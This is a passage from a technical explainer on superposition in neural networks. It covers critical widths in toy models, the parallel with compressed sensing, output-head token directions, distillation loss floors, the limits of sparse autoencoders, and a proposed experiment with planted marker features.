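The limited capacity explains why the model stores some features and drops others. If r features share m dimensions equally, each has capacity m/r, and a stored feature's loss is inversely proportional to its capacity. At half the critical width, dividing the capacity equally among all 10,000 features makes each one's loss as high as if the model had dropped it. Dividing it among only 5,000 and dropping the rest halves the loss of each stored feature and lowers the average loss over all 10,000 by 25 percent.

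So returns increase as a feature's capacity rises from zero to m*/n, about 0.027 of a dimension here, and diminish after that. Storing a feature with less capacity than this is never worthwhile. Below the critical width, the best division gives some features m*/n each and the others none. Above it, there is enough capacity for every feature to get more than m*/n, and the best division is equal.

Each feature in the wide model still jumps, as the extra feature does in the two-feature model, because its vector has either ordinary length or almost none. But one feature changes the stored fraction by only 1/10,000, and the features switch a few at a time as the width grows, so the fraction changes gradually. Similarly, when water boils in a closed vessel, each drop is either liquid or vapour, but the proportion of vapour changes steadily as heat flows in.

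Guo and colleagues therefore call the transition continuous and use r/n as the order parameter. This fraction rises to 1 without a jump and stays there, with a kink at m*. In the formulas above, the slope of the lowest loss with respect to width is the same on both sides of m*, and only the curvature changes. In the two-feature model, the slope jumps at the boundary.

The 2022 experiments had already produced a partial representation. In Elhage and colleagues' runs with antipodal pairs, 30 dimensions held about 60 of the 400 identical features, and doubling the width doubled the number stored, as the formula for r/n predicts. But a feature in an antipodal pair interferes with only one other feature, while a feature at the critical width of the larger model overlaps with nearly all the others. The Gaussian approximation requires many features to interfere at once, so it cannot account for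 pairs, triangles or pentagons.

### Unequal frequencies and crowded inputs

Guo and colleagues then let the densities follow a power law, with the i-th feature's density proportional to i^(−ε). At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most frequent feature is about five times as dense as the average, and the rarest is 0.8 times as dense as the average. The vectors still formed two groups, and the more frequent features were in the stored group. As the width grew, the rare features joined that group last.

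As in the pentagon experiment, making a feature rarer reduces the loss from dropping it but not the interference from other features. Because a rarer feature is inactive more often, it also needs a more negative bias to avoid false readings, which makes its readout worse when it is active. More unequal frequencies therefore raised the critical width, since the rarest features determine the width at which the last feature is stored.

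The loss fell at the same time. In models that stored every feature, frequent features received more capacity, measured by the best linear readout of the vectors after rescaling them to length 1. They also had shorter vectors and less negative biases, because they had less crosstalk to filter out. A calculation for small differences in frequency predicted the direction of all these changes but overestimated their size.

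When feature frequencies are very unequal, features no longer divide clearly into stored and dropped. With one active feature on average and ε = 2, the lengths varied smoothly from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even at small widths. The transition between the two groups stayed well defined only up to an ε of about 1.

The critical width also rose when Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more between inputs but kept the average at 20 and treated all features alike. Inputs with more active features have more crosstalk, which raises the loss of stored features, while the loss of dropped features depends only on how often each one occurs. If all features were always active together, a single vector could record that they are active, but Guo and colleagues did not test correlations that strong.

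These are the only correlations they studied. They also note that their theory assumes features are directions, that it describes the loss over the whole input distribution rather than a finite dataset, and that they have not checked it for other architectures or losses. The choice of loss may matter a great deal, because the partial phase could depend on squared error, as the split between computed and ignored features did in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network.

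### The parallel with compressed sensing

The expression Ē log(n/Ē) has the same form as a well-known bound in compressed sensing, which concerns recovering a vector of n numbers, at most k of them nonzero, from m measurements, each a fixed weighted sum of the n numbers. In various settings, recovery is possible if and only if m is at least a constant times k log(n/k).

Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to compressed sensing in 2022. The toy model solves a similar problem but has only one linear map and one nonlinear step, while a compressed-sensing algorithm can do any computation. A width too small for every algorithm is also too small for the toy model, so the compressed-sensing bound limits how much superposition is possible. At a fixed density, k is about pn, and the bound becomes a constant times n·p·log(1/p). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the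 width, though the ratio of features to width can be higher when features are rarer. With Ē = pn, the bound is the same expression as the critical width.

They also noticed that both fields have sharp transitions and called the parallel "suspicious". They did not see how to connect the two, because compressed sensing is about recovering the whole vector, while their phase diagrams follow a single feature. The critical width partly connects them because it concerns all the features at once. Guo and colleagues suggest that training stops storing all the features at the width where the layer becomes too narrow for one thresholding step to decode a fixed set of directions. The crosstalk formula supports this in terms of scale, since at m* the bias needed to silence inactive features is about as large as the signal of an active one.

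Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove when one thresholding step is enough. In their version, features are 0 or 1, the directions are given in advance, and the readout succeeds on an input if it is positive for exactly the active features. Suppose it must succeed on every input with at most k active features. Each feature's bias must then cancel the largest false reading that k other features can produce, but leave the readout positive when the feature is active and k − 1 others push it down. This is possible if and only if, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps add up to less than the squared length of the feature's direction.

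When n exceeds m + 1, all directions have length 1, and every pair overlaps by the same amount, ignoring sign, each overlap is about 1/√m and the largest allowed k is about √m/2. If such a set of 10,000 directions existed in 350 dimensions, one ReLU step would handle any 10 active features and fail on some inputs with 11. So the width needed in the worst case grows with the square of k. Shi and colleagues report that purely linear decoders also need a width nearly quadratic in k.

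When the active features are chosen at random, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the crosstalk grows only with the square root of k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout then succeeds with high probability for k up to the order of m/log n. One ReLU step therefore comes close to the best algorithms, which need m on the order of k log(n/k).

Exact recovery is still a much stricter standard than the one that training meets. With 50 of 10,000 on/off features active and a width of 350, Guo and colleagues' models already store every feature, but the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.37. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would therefore report roughly 900 inactive features as active. The theorem's sufficient condition for a 99 percent chance of no mistakes is about 6,700 dimensions, even with overlaps as small as possible. The real requirement may be lower,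 because the proof uses general-purpose bounds. Squared error doesn't require every feature to be read correctly, and at 350 dimensions the model lowers its average loss by storing features that it reads badly.

The two problems also differ below the threshold. In compressed sensing, the measurements are fixed, so when m is too small, recovery of the whole vector almost always fails. A trained model can change its directions, so it can drop some features and keep the others. By the small-crosstalk formula, it would still store about half of the features at half the critical width. Guo and colleagues also trained a version with fixed random directions, where training could change only one shared length and one shared bias. As the width grows, its loss curve bends much like that of the model with trained directions, but it has no partial phase, because it cannot drop one feature and keep another.

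## Looking for the same transitions in trained networks

If the toy diagrams apply to language models, features that are both rare and unimportant should be missing from a trained layer, and frequent or important features should have directions closer to perpendicular to the rest. There should also be a threshold like the critical width in the wide models of Guo and colleagues, where the fraction of stored features reaches 1 and the loss curve bends.

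Whether a real layer is above its critical width depends mostly on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows. Suppose a layer has a million features to store. If 100 of them are active on a typical input, Ē log(n/Ē) is about 920. If 300 are active, it is about 2,430. By this estimate, a layer of width 1,024 could store every feature in the first case but would have to drop many in the second.

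Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition was likely to generalize beyond their toy models, as was the split between neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They called the geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain". They put phase diagrams in neither group, although they based their hope that every model has some regime without superposition on them. They also expected features in real networks to be correlated and to differ in frequency and importance, and said that they were far from a comprehensive theory of that case.

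### Token directions in the output layer

The output head, a language model's last matrix, is the one place where researchers have a complete list of things to represent. It has a row of m numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model scores each token as a possible next one by taking the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. The rows therefore act as feature directions, with the tokens as the features.

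Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these rows in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and widths of at most a few thousand. Because every row had a length above zero, they concluded that language models represent every token and so are in what they call strong superposition, which corresponds to full representation in the wide toy models.

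They also rescaled the rows to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over all pairs. The average fell roughly as 1/m, although they called the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line. An average of 1/m is close to the smallest possible. For 50,304 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, the lower bound is 0.00096, and random directions give 0.00098. An average near 1/m therefore means that the rows are spread widely, but it doesn't show that training arranged them, because random rows would give the same result.

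The row lengths are weaker evidence than they look. In the ReLU output model, a dropped feature has a vector of length zero because the model does best by giving it a constant output. In an output head, however, scores become probabilities, so a rare token's score has to be well below those of the plausible tokens. Training can achieve this by giving the token a long row that points away from typical activation vectors. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that this kind of loss may favour non-zero rows with negative overlaps for unimportant tokens, but they did not study why the models are in this regime. A token that the model never predicts correctly could therefore still have a long row. A better test would be whether the model raises a rare token's probability in the contexts where that token actually comes next.

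The measurements also don't test the second prediction, that frequent features get more room. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in four text collections and found that frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the most common tokens are tens of thousands of times as frequent as the rarest. They did not report whether the rows for frequent tokens overlap less with other rows. Row length would be a poor substitute for overlap, because the toy models gave opposite results for it. Frequent features had longer vectors than rare ones in Liu and colleagues' toy models, where the training rule pulled lengths toward 1, but shorter ones in Guo and colleagues' models.

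Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head but do not identify what limits the loss in the rest of the network. Tokens are also unusual features because the vocabulary is fixed in advance and the architecture gives each token a row, whether or not the model needs it. Features inside the network have no directions reserved for them.

### Distilling a model into narrower ones

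In distillation, a smaller network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). A small student's loss often stops falling at some floor, whatever the training method. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute this floor to teacher features that do not fit into the student's narrower layers.

In their theory, a student keeps the most important features, up to a limit set by its width, and loses the rest entirely. They first tested this on the ReLU output model with 10, 20 or 40 features of decreasing importance and at most 10 dimensions. The predicted and measured floors correlated at 0.93.

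They then used Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers of width 1,024, as the teacher. To count its features, they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the directions in the list latents and often treat each one as an estimate of a feature. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and trained on 300 million tokens of text.

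At layer 12, 28,665 latents were active on more than one token in 100,000, and about 218 were active on an average token. Sarkar and Deka take their capacity formula from compressed sensing. It amounts to the expression Ē log(n/Ē) with a constant of exactly 1, and here it gives

```
218.3 × log(28,665 / 218.3) ≈ 1,065
```

For the other two layers the result was 1,147 and 1,186. All three values are above the teacher's own width.

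Sarkar and Deka trained students of five widths, all with 24 layers, for 30,000 steps. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero if they match. They multiplied the predicted feature loss by a fitted factor of 8.97 to convert it to the same units. They used the widest student's loss as a baseline that does not depend on width. The last two columns compare the measured and predicted loss above that baseline.

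| Student width | Parameters | Features the formula drops | Measured loss per token | Measured excess over baseline | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

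With a fitted baseline of 0.623, the formula accounts for 99.3 percent of the variance in the five losses. Guo and colleagues list the study among the observations that agree with their theory.

But the experiment can't show a threshold, because all five students are narrower than 1,065. A smooth power law in the width, 11.6 · m^(−0.47) + 0.13, fits the five points about equally well and has no critical width. The formula also predicts only about a fifth of the measured excess at width 768.

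The explanation does not fit the widest student. This student has the same width, depth and number of parameters as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.586 must come from training, not from a lack of room. Sarkar and Deka nevertheless describe this loss as consistent with a critical width above 1,024. By their formula, this student drops 1,097 features, but they counted those features in the teacher, which stores them in a layer of the same width. So either the constant in the formula is too strict or the number of latents is not a good count of the features.

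Narrower students can also compute less, not just store less. The student of width 128 has about 1/23 of the teacher's parameters and an eighth as many neurons in each layer, so almost any account of distillation would predict a higher loss for it. Training longer would also change the loss floors somewhat, since 10,000 more steps lowered this student's loss by 2.8 percent.

The estimate of the critical width depends heavily on how many of the sparse autoencoder's latents are active on an average token, and the experimenter's choice of sparsity penalty affects that number. If it were 109 instead of 218, the formula would give a critical width of about 610, and the two widest students would be above the threshold. For layer 8, the paper gives 235 active latents per token in its table of measurements but about 7,400 in its description of the training. The second figure would give a critical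 width of about 10,600.

Finally, Sarkar and Deka tested whether the students still represent six properties of a text, such as whether it is in French, contains code or is about sports. Linear probes on layer 12 could read all six from the student of width 128 almost as accurately as from the teacher, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that the extra loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features that each matter very little. The probe results fit the theory, but a small student should keep such broad properties under any account. They did not probe for any of the 25,219 features that should be missing according to the formula, and they list such a test as future work.

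### Loss curves of separately trained models

Another sign of a transition would be a bend in the loss as models get wider. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fit the losses of two model families, Pythia and Chinchilla, with separate terms for training, width and depth. The width term falls as 1/m, as the loss does in the toy models well above the critical width. The formula fits once the models are wide and deep enough. For Pythia, they consider the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

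These fits can't locate a critical width because they use one exponent for the whole range, and a transition would change the exponent. The smallest models depart from the formula, as they would if they were dropping features. But Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so small ones could depart from it for many other reasons.

### Why missing features are hard to find

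Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can't say which ones it has dropped. Elhage and colleagues considered this the main difficulty in studying superposition in real networks. They suggested building a model without superposition and using its features as a reference, even if that model performed poorly.

Dropped features are especially hard to find because methods that search the activations for directions can only find features that the network kept. To identify a dropped feature, researchers have to choose a property in advance and test whether the network represents it.

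A linear probe can miss a feature that only a non-linear decoder can read, as in the antipodal pair. A probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) on random one-layer networks. For any two on/off inputs, a suitable linear readout can tell whether both are on, although nobody trained the network to compute this.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of properties, but they have a version of the same storage problem. Take a feature of strength x, and suppose that the autoencoder minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ times each latent's activation, as Sarkar and Deka's does. Giving the feature its own latent lowers the average loss by

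```
p (x − λ/2)²
```

provided x is above λ/2. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, the best choice is to keep the features for which this quantity is largest, so the rare ones go first. If a layer stored a million features, an autoencoder with 32,768 latents would leave out at least 96 percent of them.

The frequency cut-off removes more latents. Some of the little-known people language models have information about, including several of Elhage's co-authors, presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A latent that responded only to one of these people would be active on too few tokens to pass Sarkar and Deka's cut-off of one in 100,000. The count would then omit the feature, although the network evidently has it.

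The count can also be too high, because an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best sparse autoencoders recovered the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. They also cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the network's features, and a missing latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding feature.

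Even a correct list of features would not be enough to draw a phase diagram, because density and importance vary together in natural text. Researchers cannot make a surname rarer without changing the text around it. Sarkar and Deka's measure of importance, a latent's average squared activation, adds to the problem because it is automatically small for a rare latent, even one that matters a great deal when active. Real features measured this way would fall in a narrow band of the diagram. If a boundary crossed that band, researchers could not tell whether density or importance was responsible.

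### Planting features of known frequency

An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by adding synthetic features to the training text of a small language model. The experimenter would try to control how often each feature occurs and how much it matters, while the model still learns ordinary language.

The experimenter could invent 2,000 marker tokens and start each training document with a random selection of them. If each marker appears with probability 0.01, a document has about 20. One summary token follows the markers. Later tokens can't attend to the markers and can read the summary token at only one layer, so all their information about the markers has to pass through a single activation vector of width m. Later in the document, a question asks whether a particular marker appeared, and the correct next token is "yes" or "no".

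Each marker is then a feature with a known density, and the weight on its question's loss sets its importance. If the model drops a marker, it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 1 percent every time, for a loss of 0.056 nats per question. With 20 active markers out of 2,000, the formula Ē log(n/Ē) gives a critical width of about 92. The true threshold would probably be higher, because the markers are on/off features and the same vector may also carry information about ordinary text. Models with widths from 32 to 512 should therefore cover both sides of the threshold.

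To draw a diagram like the ones for two and three features, the experimenter would vary the density and loss weight of 20 of the markers and leave the rest unchanged. The varied group has to be small because frequent markers interfere with all the others.

The experimenter can build test documents in which a rare marker appears as often as a common one. Subtracting the average summary vector of documents without the marker from the average of those with it gives an estimate of the marker's direction. The experimenter can then calculate that direction's length, its overlap with other markers' directions, and its capacity. The model's own answers show whether it can use the marker, while a separately trained decoder shows whether the summary vector contains the information at all. Repeating the estimate with shuffled labels would show how long a direction can look by chance.

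The clearest evidence for a boundary would be that, among markers of equal density and weight, the model answers some well and others only at the guessing rate. The group at the guessing rate should shrink and then disappear as the width grows. If accuracy in narrow models instead fell by a similar amount for every marker, there would be no partial phase. That outcome is plausible because language models do not train on squared error, and the split in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network disappeared under another loss.

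Two controls would show whether a marker is missing because the model lacks room or because it needs more training. In a model far wider than the critical width, all the markers should be readable, so if any are missing, the model has not had time to learn them. Near a boundary, the experimenter could also train some models with a high weight on a marker and then lower it, and train others with a low weight and then raise it. If the outcome depends on the starting weight, the two arrangements are separate local minima, as in the small toy models.

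Success would show that a network trained on language can have such a boundary, but not that its natural features are near one. The same models could also test the tools for studying natural features. The experimenter could train a sparse autoencoder on the summary vectors and check which markers get a latent. This would measure how often the autoencoder misses a feature that the network stores, and how that rate depends on the feature's frequency.
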